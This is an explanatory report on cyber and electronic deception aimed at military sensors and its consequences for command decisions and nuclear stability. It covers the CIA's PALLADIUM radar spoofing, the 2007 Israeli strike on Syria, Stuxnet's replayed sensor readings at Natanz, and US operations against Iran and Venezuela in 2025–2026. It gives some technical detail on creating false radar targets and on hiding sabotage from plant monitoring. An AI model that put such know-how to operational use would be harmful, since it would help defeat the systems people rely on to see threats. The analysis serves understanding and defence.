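# Cyber Operations Against Sensor Data and the Fog of War: Effects on Military Decisions and Nuclear Stability

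## How false data reaches a military decision

Military deception means deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain an advantage over an opponent. For most of history, the opponent's information came from scouts, spies and what commanders could see for themselves. A modern headquarters relies on radars, satellites, data links and software. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes commanders who once relied on radio reports and now watch live video and a shared digital map of the battle. Anyone who can break into that equipment, or fool the sensors that feed it, can change what a commander believes from a distance.

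*Fog of war* means the uncertainty about forces, intentions and events under which commanders decide, and this uncertainty is much older than modern sensors. The phrase goes back to *On War*, in which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends are hidden in "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". That is the modern English translation, quoted by Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute; an older one has "clouds" instead of "fog". Clausewitz also wrote that new information can leave a commander less certain than before. Reports arrive piecemeal, and the commander hesitates because each one corrects some premise of the plan without overturning it, a problem that more sensors would not obviously solve.

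*Situational awareness* is a decision-maker's picture of what is happening, what it means and what may happen next. These three parts come from a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises them as perception, comprehension and projection. False data can damage any of them. For example, a commander may know where all the aircraft are but be wrong about why they are there.

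### From radar echo to order

Suppose an air-defence radar detects an aircraft approaching a border. The radar sends out a pulse of radio energy, and the aircraft reflects a little of it. The echo's delay gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The echo is only a bump in a noisy signal, and the radar's processor keeps it if it exceeds a set threshold. Software then joins successive detections into a track with a course and a speed.

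False data can enter a radar without any computer intrusion. A decoy (an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target) may reflect radio waves as a bomber would. In *spoofing*, a hostile transmitter sends a counterfeit echo that the receiver accepts as real. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes emitters that could make an armed drone register on several kinds of sensor as an unarmed cargo plane. An intruder inside the radar's computer could instead change the track after a genuine echo has arrived.

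The track then travels by cable, radio or satellite to an operations centre. On the way, an adversary can block, alter or delay it. During a four-minute delay, a jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour moves 60 kilometres from its reported position.

At the operations centre, *sensor fusion* combines reports from several sensors into one picture. The software matches one radar's track with another's and checks the result against flight plans, transponder replies and files of known signatures. A corrupted reference file can cause the software to mislabel an aircraft even when every sensor is working properly. Fusion also gives operators a single symbol on the display, marked friendly, hostile or unknown, and they may not know whether it is based on data from four sensors or one.

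The last stage is the briefing. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA's research office, divide the people involved into monitors who collect information, analysts who evaluate it, gatekeepers who choose what to pass upward, and decision-makers. A deceiver's signal may reach them as intended, arrive garbled, or never arrive. Even if it arrives intact, they may misread or dismiss it. The same can happen to true reports. Software now does part of the analysts' and gatekeepers' work. In the war on Iran, US forces used AI tools to synthesise intelligence and help prioritise targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

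To succeed, a deception must do more than put a false track on a screen. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes US doctrine as treating enemy sensors as the route and the enemy decision-maker as the target, and as requiring a plan to aim at a specific decision. Daniel and Herbig apply a stricter test, in which the deceiver must change a belief, the belief must change an action, and the deceiver must gain from that action. They complain that people often call a deception successful once it has changed a belief.

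### Blinding and falsifying

*Blinding* stops data from reaching its user, while *falsifying* alters or inserts data so that the user sees something untrue.

Operators usually notice blinding because the screen goes dark or the link drops. They may mistake the attack for a technical fault, but they know they have lost information and can telephone a neighbouring radar station, switch to a backup or raise the alert level. When data is falsified, the equipment still appears to work normally. Deleting a single track from a working display also counts as falsifying, because the display then wrongly shows that patch of sky as empty. In *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, Cimbala and Lowther worry that an intruder in a missile warning system might insert attacks that are not happening or hide weapons that are on their way.

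Hidden objects may be the harder of the two to detect. In a chapter of the volume by Daniel and colleagues, Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics used a diagram of possible causes to estimate why cars fail to start. Some received a diagram missing three of its seven main branches. They should have moved all the cases from those branches into "other problems", but they moved only about half. Heuer infers that intelligence analysts, who work on less familiar problems, probably do no better at allowing for evidence they never received.

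The damage continues after operators discover a false track, because they then have to ask which other tracks are false. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, predicted data corruption in any full-scale war with a peer adversary. It warned that commanders might rapidly lose trust in their information and find that trust very hard to regain. Small teams playing the attacker in US exercises had already caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion.

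People also make the opposite error and keep believing information they know has been discredited. Heuer cites students who did well or badly at logic problems because experimenters had taught them well or badly. Even after the experimenters explained this, the students kept their impressions of their own ability. A headquarters that discovers a falsified feed may therefore distrust good data from the same source while still acting on conclusions it drew from the false data.

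### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the loss of trust measurable. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after a report equals its probability beforehand, times the chance of getting that report if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall chance of getting that report. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

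P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator counts true and false alarms together:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

A hypothetical warning system gives an alarm for 99 of every 100 real attacks and a false alarm on 1 of every 100 quiet days. If the staff put the chance of an attack today at 1 in 1,000, an alarm raises their estimate only to about 9 per cent, because most alarms come on the far more common quiet days. If they start at 1 in 10 during a crisis, the same alarm raises the estimate to about 92 per cent.

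Now suppose the staff learn that an adversary can insert alarms, and they judge that false ones will appear on 10 quiet days in 100. An alarm then implies about a 1 per cent chance of attack in calm times and 52 per cent in the crisis. The sensor still detects attacks as well as before, but the staff have less reason to believe its true alarms. In the extreme case, an alarm is equally likely with or without an attack, so it carries no information and gives the staff no reason to change their earlier estimate.

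Heuer reached the same conclusion from psychology. An analyst who suspects deception discounts all the evidence and relies on preconceptions instead. He concluded that greater alertness therefore makes the analyst easier to fool when the deceiver is feeding those preconceptions. Stubbornness does help if the deceiver wants to change the analyst's mind. The arithmetic is weakest in its starting estimate, because nobody has a reliable frequency for surprise attacks.

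### Confusing an enemy and convincing one

Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect. *Ambiguity-increasing deception* adds plausible explanations, so the target is unsure which is true. *Misleading deception* makes the target confident in one wrong explanation. The Allied deceptions around the Normandy landings of June 1944 included both kinds.

Plan Bodyguard, which covered the whole of Europe, was largely an ambiguity-increasing deception. The Allies staged threats of invasion against Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more believable than others but had to consider them, and this was one reason they kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France.

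The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England, so in Fortitude South they tried to mislead the Germans about the force's purpose. German planners already expected a landing near Calais, on the shortest crossing. As Askew and Salinas recount, the Allies generated radio traffic for a mixture of real and fictitious units, built fake headquarters, passed details through double agents and gave General George Patton command of an army that did not exist, so that any landing in Normandy would look like a diversion. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the real invasion, waiting for a second one.

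Daniel and Herbig place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete misdirection, because German commanders still spread troops from Belgium to Cherbourg as insurance. They also concede that nobody can determine how much difference the deception made. It reinforced a belief the Germans already held, and they might have waited at Calais without it.

The wider historical record suggests that deception helps attackers. Posey and Zesinger cite Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles between 1914 and 1969, in which attackers who used neither surprise nor deception had casualty ratios of about 1 to 1.1. The ratio was 1 to 1.3 with deception alone, 1 to 2 with surprise alone, and 1 to 6.3 with both. Most of the benefit of deception seems to come through surprise. These are correlations, and good commanders may be more likely to attempt both. Heuer adds that historians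 seldom record cases in which a government saw deception where there was none.

### Why forces combine methods

US doctrine, as reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Information Related Capabilities* (2021), defines cyberspace operations as those intended to achieve objectives "in or through cyberspace". It defines electronic warfare as the use of electromagnetic and directed energy to control the spectrum or attack the enemy. In the border radar example, breaking into the radar's computer is a cyber operation, and aiming a transmitter at its antenna is electronic warfare. An inflatable aircraft parked where a satellite will photograph it is a physical decoy, which needs no signal.

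Armed forces plan cyber intrusions, jamming and decoys together. The US Army coordinates the first two under one heading, cyberspace electromagnetic activities, and C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air, missile threats* (2017) reported that US joint doctrine on air and missile threats listed both alongside aircraft, missiles and artillery. Forces combine these methods partly because each has different limits. A cyber intrusion can take long preparation and may fail after a software change, while jamming works only within range and the target usually notices it. Decoys are cheap, but they affect only the sensors that observe them.

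The other reason is sensor fusion. Operators will suspect a fault if one radar shows an aircraft where every other sensor shows empty sky, but not if two sensors agree. In the calm-weather example above, one alarm raised the chance of attack to 9 per cent. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise it to about 91 per cent. But that calculation holds only if the two systems err independently, and an adversary who feeds false data to both breaks that assumption without the staff knowing. Heuer found that people make the same mistake. Test subjects predicting a student's class standing were far more confident with a single grade than with two grades that disagreed, although their predictions were almost identical. He concluded that a deceiver should control as many channels as possible.

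### Nuclear deterrence and the value of uncertainty

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by threatening consequences. Between nuclear-armed states, it depends on a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. If one state could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a single attack, it might be tempted to try, and the other, fearing this, might be tempted to fire first. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first.

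Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order their launch. *Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) is the set of people, sensors and communication links used to warn of an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Some of these sensors and links also serve conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement.

Strategists disagree about how false data affects deterrence. One view is that uncertainty makes states cautious. The US Army's 2019 deception manual, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception*, lists delay and operational paralysis among the expected effects of deception that increases ambiguity. For nuclear forces, the argument is that a state will not dare to attack if it cannot be sure of finding every enemy missile. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), reviewed in Insight Turkey, Edward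 Geist expects AI-enabled "fog-of-war machines" to keep would-be attackers unsure.

Cimbala and Lowther fear that leaders who distrust their own warning data may lose the confidence to wait, and may prefer to strike before an intruder disables the systems they need to do so. For this reason, they rank deceiving a command network as more dangerous than destroying it. They think smaller arsenals make this problem worse, since a state with few weapons has more to fear from losing some. They also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought that pre-emption could be the only rational reason to start an all-out nuclear war, and that each side's beliefs about what the other is about to do therefore matter enormously.

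The first argument concerns an attacker who does not know where the targets are, and the second concerns a defender who does not know whether an attack has begun or whether its own orders will get through. Both could hold in the same crisis, and leaders cannot choose between them by applying a general rule for deciding under uncertainty. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), Ben-Haim advises leaders to rank options by how well they protect critical outcomes against surprise. This rule favours waiting if the submarines are safe, but it could favour firing if the command links are failing.

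How commanders respond to confusion also depends on how much time they have. The evidence that confused commanders delay comes largely from conventional campaigns, in which delay was possible. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, cites crews who had very little time: US Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Those crews fired on ambiguous data even though nobody had deceived them. There is less evidence that confusion would have the same effect in a nuclear crisis. Cimbala and Lowther note that no Cold War crisis involved states with both nuclear weapons and advanced cyber weapons, so their case rests mainly on reasoning about what frightened leaders would do.

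## False radar targets and replayed instrument readings

Governments rarely admit to falsifying an opponent's instruments, and victims seldom publish what their screens showed, but two cases are well documented. A retired CIA engineer described how the agency put false aircraft on Soviet radar screens in the 1960s, and outside researchers analysed Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges while the plant's displays showed normal readings. There is much weaker support for the claim that Israel fed Syria's air defences a false picture during its 2007 air strike on a Syrian reactor.

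### PALLADIUM's ghost aircraft

The CIA started PALLADIUM to find out how small an aircraft Soviet radars could detect. The agency was building the Oxcart, a successor to the U-2 spy plane that would fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound. Its designers had shaped it to reflect very little radar energy, but whether it could avoid detection depended on the power and sensitivity of the Soviet radars. The agency had no hard information about either, as Gene Poteat recalls in *Engineering in the CIA* (1999).

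Poteat's team first measured how strongly each radar transmitted and in which directions, using aircraft with concealed antennas that flew along the Berlin air corridors and around the edges of the communist countries. This measurement programme expanded in 1962–63, according to *Quality Elint* (Goldberg 1968), a declassified article from the CIA's internal journal. For one large radar, the team also needed the exact size of the antenna. They had a photograph of it standing on a brick base, so they asked the agency's spies to steal a brick from the manufacturer to give them the scale.

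The team still had to measure the sensitivity of the receivers and the skill of the crews, which it could test only by giving them something to detect. PALLADIUM's equipment picked up the radar's pulse, held it in an electronic delay line and transmitted a copy back. Because a radar judges distance by an echo's delay, the late copy looked like an aircraft farther away than the transmitter. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and an echo covers the distance twice, so each extra microsecond of delay moved the false target 150 metres farther away. Steadily shortening the delay made the target appear to approach. To simulate an aircraft approaching at 900 kilometres an hour, the delay would have to shrink by about 1.7 microseconds every second.

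The strength of the copied signal determined how large the aircraft appeared. The team already knew the radar's power, so they could imitate anything from a nearly invisible aircraft to a large bomber. They also had to know which false aircraft the crews had noticed. They eventually found Soviet communication links that carried the crews' tracking reports and that the United States could monitor in real time. From then on, each operation included a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

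One operation Poteat describes took place during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Navy stationed a destroyer carrying the PALLADIUM equipment off Havana, with only the antenna above the radar's horizon. The ghost aircraft imitated a US fighter from Key West about to fly over Cuba. Meanwhile, a submarine entered Havana Bay to release balloon-borne metallic spheres of several sizes into the ghost's path. The team expected the early-warning radar to track the ghost and the SA-2 anti-aircraft missile crews to switch on their own radar, which would also show the spheres. The smallest sphere the crews reported would indicate the smallest aircraft they could track. Russian and Spanish linguists from the NSA listened for those reports on the destroyer.

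Cuban fighters took off to intercept the false target, and the operators kept it just ahead of them. Then a pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the system off.

The account of the pilot's radio call comes from Poteat's memory, published 37 years later. The War Zone's *CIA's Predecessor to the SR-71 Blackbird Tested Electron Guns* also describes the CIA producing false returns on radars in Cuba and observing the response. The deception easily met Daniel and Herbig's test for success because the crews believed the aircraft was real, they acted on that belief, and the CIA got the measurement it wanted. The measurement was bad news for the CIA, since it confirmed that Soviet radars would detect and track the Oxcart.

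### The 2007 strike on Syria

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged that it was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, according to *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Israel admitted the strike only in March 2018, as Israel Hayom reported in *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018). Syria had spent decades building one of the region's densest air-defence systems, yet all the Israeli fighters returned safely, although they were not stealth aircraft.

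The best-known explanation came from the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. Its first report, which ABC News carried as *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007), relied on unnamed people in the US aerospace industry and retired military officials. They indicated that Israel had used something like Suter, a US airborne system for attacking networks. They said Suter's operators beam data into an enemy's antennas and can then see what the enemy's sensors detect, insert false targets, and even take over as system administrator to point the sensors away from approaching aircraft. But they were describing what the American system could do, and the reporters did not know which techniques Israel had combined in the raid.

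Seven weeks later, *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007) gave a fuller account. US intelligence analysts told the magazine's reporters that Israel had attacked a single radar site near the Turkish border with bombs and electronic attack, and that almost immediately the whole Syrian radar system "went off the air". The analysts mentioned brute-force jamming but also contended that Israel had penetrated the network, from the air and through links between computers. Another unnamed specialist spoke of "diversions and spoofs" higher up the command system. Pinchas Buchris, then director general of Israel's defence ministry, spoke on the record, but about the value of network attack in general.

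Later retellings make firmer claims. Popular Science's *The War Of Zeros And Ones* states as fact that the Israelis showed Syrian operators a false radar screen image that made everything look normal as the jets flew in. Airforce Technology argued that the *Aviation Week* details "should be authoritative" because the United States had advised Israel on weaknesses in Syria's defences. CCDCOE cites Airforce Technology for its description of Suter. Much of the story goes back to one magazine's anonymous informants, though a reader who found all these accounts might think that several sources had confirmed it.

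Other well-sourced accounts point to ordinary jamming. Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike* and wrote that Israel had blinded the air defences with "standard electronic scrambling tools". Ellen Nakashima's *U.S. accelerating cyberweapon research* (2012) reports that several former US officials also thought radar jamming from an aircraft more likely than a cyberweapon. *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* (2009) notes that the first accounts had blamed jamming too. Another theory was that someone had built a hidden "kill switch" into the Syrian radar's chips. Adee (2008), in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, describes that idea spreading widely among military and technology bloggers.

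These accounts differ on whether Israel blinded the Syrian operators by taking their radars off the air or falsified the data so that working screens showed a quiet sky. Reports of the Syrian response conflict and don't settle the question. The state news agency announced the next day that air-defence units had confronted the planes and driven them off. Yaakov Katz wrote in the Jerusalem Post in 2010 that Syrian crews fired missiles as the planes were leaving, but the Israelis told Makovsky that Syria launched no missiles.

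The raid may not have needed any falsified data. The planes followed the Turkish border to avoid radar, and a retired officer told Fulghum and colleagues that Syria had kept the reactor so secret that it assigned too few defences to the site. Jamming, a bombed radar station and a weakly defended target seem enough to explain the outcome. Israel may have done more, but nobody has published Syrian radar records or attack code that would show it. The 2007 raid is therefore a poor precedent for judging later claims, including those about the 2025 strikes on Iran.

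### Replayed readings at Natanz

The evidence on Stuxnet is much better because the malware spread far beyond its target and researchers could study its code. In June 2012 the New York Times and the Washington Post attributed it to the United States and Israel, in reports collected in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). The most detailed technical account is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, who found two quite different attacks inside the malware.

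Both attacks targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its centrifuges spun uranium gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute in a near vacuum. They were an old design that broke often, so Iran added a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it from its neighbours so that engineers could replace it while the rest kept running. If too many closed valves caused the gas pressure to rise, an exhaust valve released some gas. Operators were used to seeing grey dots on their screens, each marking an isolated centrifuge.

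The earlier attack, from 2007 or before, took over the industrial computers that ran this protection system. The malware placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own control program. Once conditions were right, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The loop went to the operators' screens as well as the control program and any automatic alarms, which would otherwise have reacted to the real pressure.

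Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas flowed into the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose. The exhaust valves, which had their own small controllers, should have opened at this point. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the calibration of their pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The malware also monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before they failed in large numbers.

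In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method that changed the speed of the rotors. One run raised their speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. The next run, about a month later, took fifty minutes to slow the centrifuges almost to a stop and bring them back up to speed. Rotors tend to break as they pass through certain speeds that make them vibrate.

In the later attack, Stuxnet suspended the normal control program during these speed changes. That program stopped updating the speed values in the computer's memory, so any display would have kept showing the last normal figures. Nobody would have found this odd, because rotor speed is supposed to stay constant. Many accounts say instead that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during the speed changes, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about it.

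Nakashima puts the number of centrifuges reportedly disabled in 2009 and 2010 at about 900. The speed attack took place in those years, so the losses are weak evidence of how well the replayed readings worked. Langner also points out that no outsider knows how many of the plant's control computers were infected, and that the problems in IAEA reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

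Even if Stuxnet caused all 900 centrifuge losses, Iran could replace them. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, and he doubts that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed it longer. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built nuclear weapons.

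In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) uses the case to dispute the popular idea that the internet gives weak states and small groups an advantage over strong ones. He argues that weapons like Stuxnet are so complex to build, and their results so uncertain, that they add only marginally to the power of already strong states. Langner's findings support him on the complexity, because the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working copy of the Iranian equipment, filled with real uranium gas, since empty centrifuges behave differently. But Langner thinks attacks on power stations or chemical plants, which use standard equipment and are easier to reach, would not need a state's resources.

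They also explain the modest damage differently. Lindsay emphasises the uncertainties that limit such attacks, whereas Langner believes the attackers kept the damage low on purpose, so that Iranian engineers would blame themselves and their machines. The code supports Langner's explanation, because the speed attack left the plant's protection system running although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. But an attack that must stay small to stay hidden is still a limited weapon, so Lindsay's conclusion still holds.

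### What the attackers had to know

The CIA could learn most of what it needed for PALLADIUM without inside access, because anyone within range can pick up a radar's signal. The Natanz attackers needed information from inside the plant, down to the numbering of individual pressure sensors. Such information also goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which alone would have made the pressure attack useless.

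How much preparation Israel needed for its strike in Syria depends on which story is true. Lieutenant Colonel Oren, who commanded the Israeli squadron responsible for airborne electronic warfare, told Katz that his crews must know exactly which radar they face, its frequency and when to hit it. Israel could have learned this by listening, as the CIA had done. Breaking into the network would have required far more preparation. According to Nakashima, adapting a cyberweapon to a target such as an air-defence system can take months or even years. The United States had done no such work on Libya's air defences when it went to war there in 2011, because nobody had expected the uprising. Israel obtained photographs of the Syrian reactor in March 2007 and bombed it in September. Six months would have been little time to start from nothing, although Israel had surely been studying Syrian air defences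 for years.

### How the attackers knew it was working

Only the PALLADIUM team could hear its targets react to the deception. Its linguists listened to the Cuban pilot in real time, so the engineer could remove the false target before the pilot fired at empty air and became suspicious.

Fulghum and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Suter system. One aircraft sent data into the enemy's antennas, and a second, the RC-135 Rivet Joint, monitored enemy signals to check the effect on the sensors. This would reveal whether a radar had changed its behaviour. Finding out whether the radar crew trusted their screens would also require intercepting their reports to commanders.

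Stuxnet's creators had plenty of data about machines but very little about the people using them. The malware read the plant's sensors and adjusted the attack accordingly, and infected office computers sent basic information back to the attackers' servers until Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the connection in August 2010. The attackers had no way to call off the attack, so the malware continued on its own. They could presumably read IAEA reports, and they could see that the plant kept running, but they could not tell from this whether the engineers trusted the displays or were quietly investigating.

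### Independent measurements

A victim can expose falsified data by measuring the same thing without using the corrupted equipment. In Cuba, a second radar farther along the coast would probably have shown nothing at the false aircraft's position, since the destroyer was sending its false echo to the radar near Havana. The fighter pilot should have been an even better check, but he reported seeing the aircraft. He was not really an independent witness, because the controllers had told him what to expect and where to look. Poteat doesn't explain what the pilot saw, which could have been one of the balloons or a speck in the place where he was looking.

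Syria's problem was communication as much as sensing. ABC News mentions press reports from the region that witnesses saw the Israeli aircraft come in from the Mediterranean, so observers with telephones might have given a warning that the radars did not. But Syria's air defences were centralised and depended on dedicated radio links, so jamming those links could have stopped a local radar crew from reporting what it saw.

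At Natanz, the screens, alarms and control program would all have indicated normal pressure because they got their data from the same infected computer. A simple pressure gauge with its own dial could have shown the rise. Langner notes that during the later attack, experienced staff who took off their protective headsets could have heard more than a hundred centrifuges slowing down together. Engineers could also have examined the traffic on the plant's network, where an infected monitoring computer would have contacted the control computers every five seconds. Langner's laboratory noticed such traffic within hours.

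Iran seems not to have looked for the malware. A former member of its computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010. A little-known Belarusian antivirus company found the malware that year. Iran's engineers had an excuse, because their centrifuges had always broken and one more failure was hardly evidence of sabotage. More failures than usual would have been better evidence, but a bad batch of parts could also have caused them.

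Suspecting deception is also not enough without other evidence to check the readings against, as Poteat found in August 1964. The US destroyer *Maddox* had reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, and the White House wanted to know whether someone had spoofed the ship's radar as the CIA had spoofed Soviet radars. Poteat asked about the weather, the state of the sea, lightning, the speed of the boats, and other ships and aircraft nearby. His boss came back with no answers and told him to decide soon. After an hour he accepted the radar operator's word that the boats were real, and the next morning's *Washington Post* reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam.

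Poteat later learned that the area had severe thunderstorms and rough seas that night, and that the blips had never formed steady tracks towards the ships. He concluded that no boats had attacked and that nobody had spoofed anything. The ship's sonar operators had also reported boats, but rough seas make sonar even less reliable than radar, and the same storm had disturbed both.

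## US cyber operations against Iranian and Venezuelan sensors, 2025–2026

According to US officials, the United States used cyber attacks to help its aircraft past opponents' defences in three operations between June 2025 and March 2026: the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites (Midnight Hammer), the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Absolute Resolve), and the opening of a war on Iran (Epic Fury). US leaders mentioned US Cyber Command's part within hours or days, whereas Israel took more than ten years to admit its 2007 raid on Syria. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, calls this an emerging policy of publicising such operations. The few details made public are almost all about radars, radios and data links that stopped working. Nobody has published evidence that Iranian or Venezuelan crews were shown a false picture.

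### Midnight Hammer, June 2025

In the early hours of 22 June 2025, Iranian time, seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and cruise missiles from a submarine struck a third site at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the raid later that day at a press conference transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Other B-2s had flown west over the Pacific as a decoy. Over Iran, US forces used more decoys, and fighters flew ahead of the bombers, firing pre-emptively at possible missile sites. Caine said that Iran's fighters never took off and that its surface-to-air missile systems apparently "did not see us". He mentioned Cyber Command only in a list of six organisations that had supported the strike.

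For months, outsiders could only guess what Cyber Command had done. The experts who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025) the next day had no inside knowledge and offered mostly hypothetical examples. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) later cited several anonymous US officials, who said Cyber Command had disrupted a separate military system connected to the three nuclear sites. They said this helped stop Iran from launching missiles at the American aircraft.

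The officials also said the attackers chose that system because breaking into a military system inside one of the fortified sites would have been harder. Using intelligence from the National Security Agency, they said, the attackers instead targeted an "aim point", a mapped node on a network such as a router or a server. An air-defence battery depends on a chain of equipment from the radar through a command post to the launcher. If one necessary part fails, the missiles may be useless even though nobody has touched the battery's own computers, so an attacker can look for the least protected part. This works only if the defenders have no way around the failed part. A crew with its own working radar and permission to fire independently could still shoot.

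The officials would not say what kind of device Cyber Command attacked, and The Record withheld some details at their request, so it is unclear whether this was an attack on sensor data. If the node carried radar tracks, the attack kept the missile crews from seeing the aircraft. If it carried launch orders, the crews may have seen the aircraft but been unable to act. Caine's remark that the missile systems did not see the bombers fits the first possibility, but the bombers' stealth could also explain it.

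### Absolute Resolve, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, US forces flew into Caracas by helicopter, about 100 feet above the water, and seized Maduro. More than 150 aircraft took part, Caine said in Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026). As the helicopters approached, he said, Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for them. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Three weeks later he credited a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. In a later statement, U.S. Cyber Command praised its staff for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but did not list the effects.

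Anonymous officials again went further, telling the New York Times that cyber attacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. The Record adds that the attacks also disrupted handheld radios. Former officials and security experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) thought the blackout looked like the work of military hackers.

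Evidence on the ground suggests that physical damage to substations caused the blackout, a simpler explanation than a cyber attack. Videos and photographs collected in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil at at least three electrical substations. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, located the damage and quotes the state electricity company as saying that the damage had put four power lines out of service. Grid engineers told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. One of them, Patrick Miller, asked why anyone who planned to shoot at the substations would also need a cyber attack.

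The reported length of the outages also suggests that the attack was not purely digital. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that there was no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. After a purely digital attack, power would more likely have returned within minutes. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a loss of internet connectivity in Caracas at the same time, according to the security firm Truesec (2026), but either a cut cable or a hacked control room would have caused that.

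Hackers may still have switched off some power before the missiles arrived, as Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested to CyberScoop. Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that this would be hard to detect afterwards because Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. After a blackout across most of the country in 2019, Maduro accused the United States of a cyber attack, while most experts blamed a fire that had destroyed transmission lines.

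There is even less public evidence about the radars. Hurel notes that outsiders do not know how many of Venezuela's Russian- and Chinese-supplied air defences were working before the raid. The US force also included EA-18G Growlers, aircraft built to jam radars, and a jammed radar may look much like a hacked one to an outsider. The power cuts may not have disabled the radars, since military radars usually have their own generators.

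### The opening of Epic Fury, February 2026

Caine said much more about Iran. The United States and Israel attacked at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February 2026, and Caine briefed reporters two days later. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers", which had begun "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond". He added that they had disrupted communications and sensor networks across the region. In *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, Matishak called this the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's role in these operations.

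The most specific account of the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first attack came from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises it. According to them, Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, one of which showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked. The cameras and compromised phone networks confirmed that Khamenei's meeting that morning was going ahead. A cyber operation then blinded the guards by disrupting mobile phone service near the compound so that they could not receive a warning.

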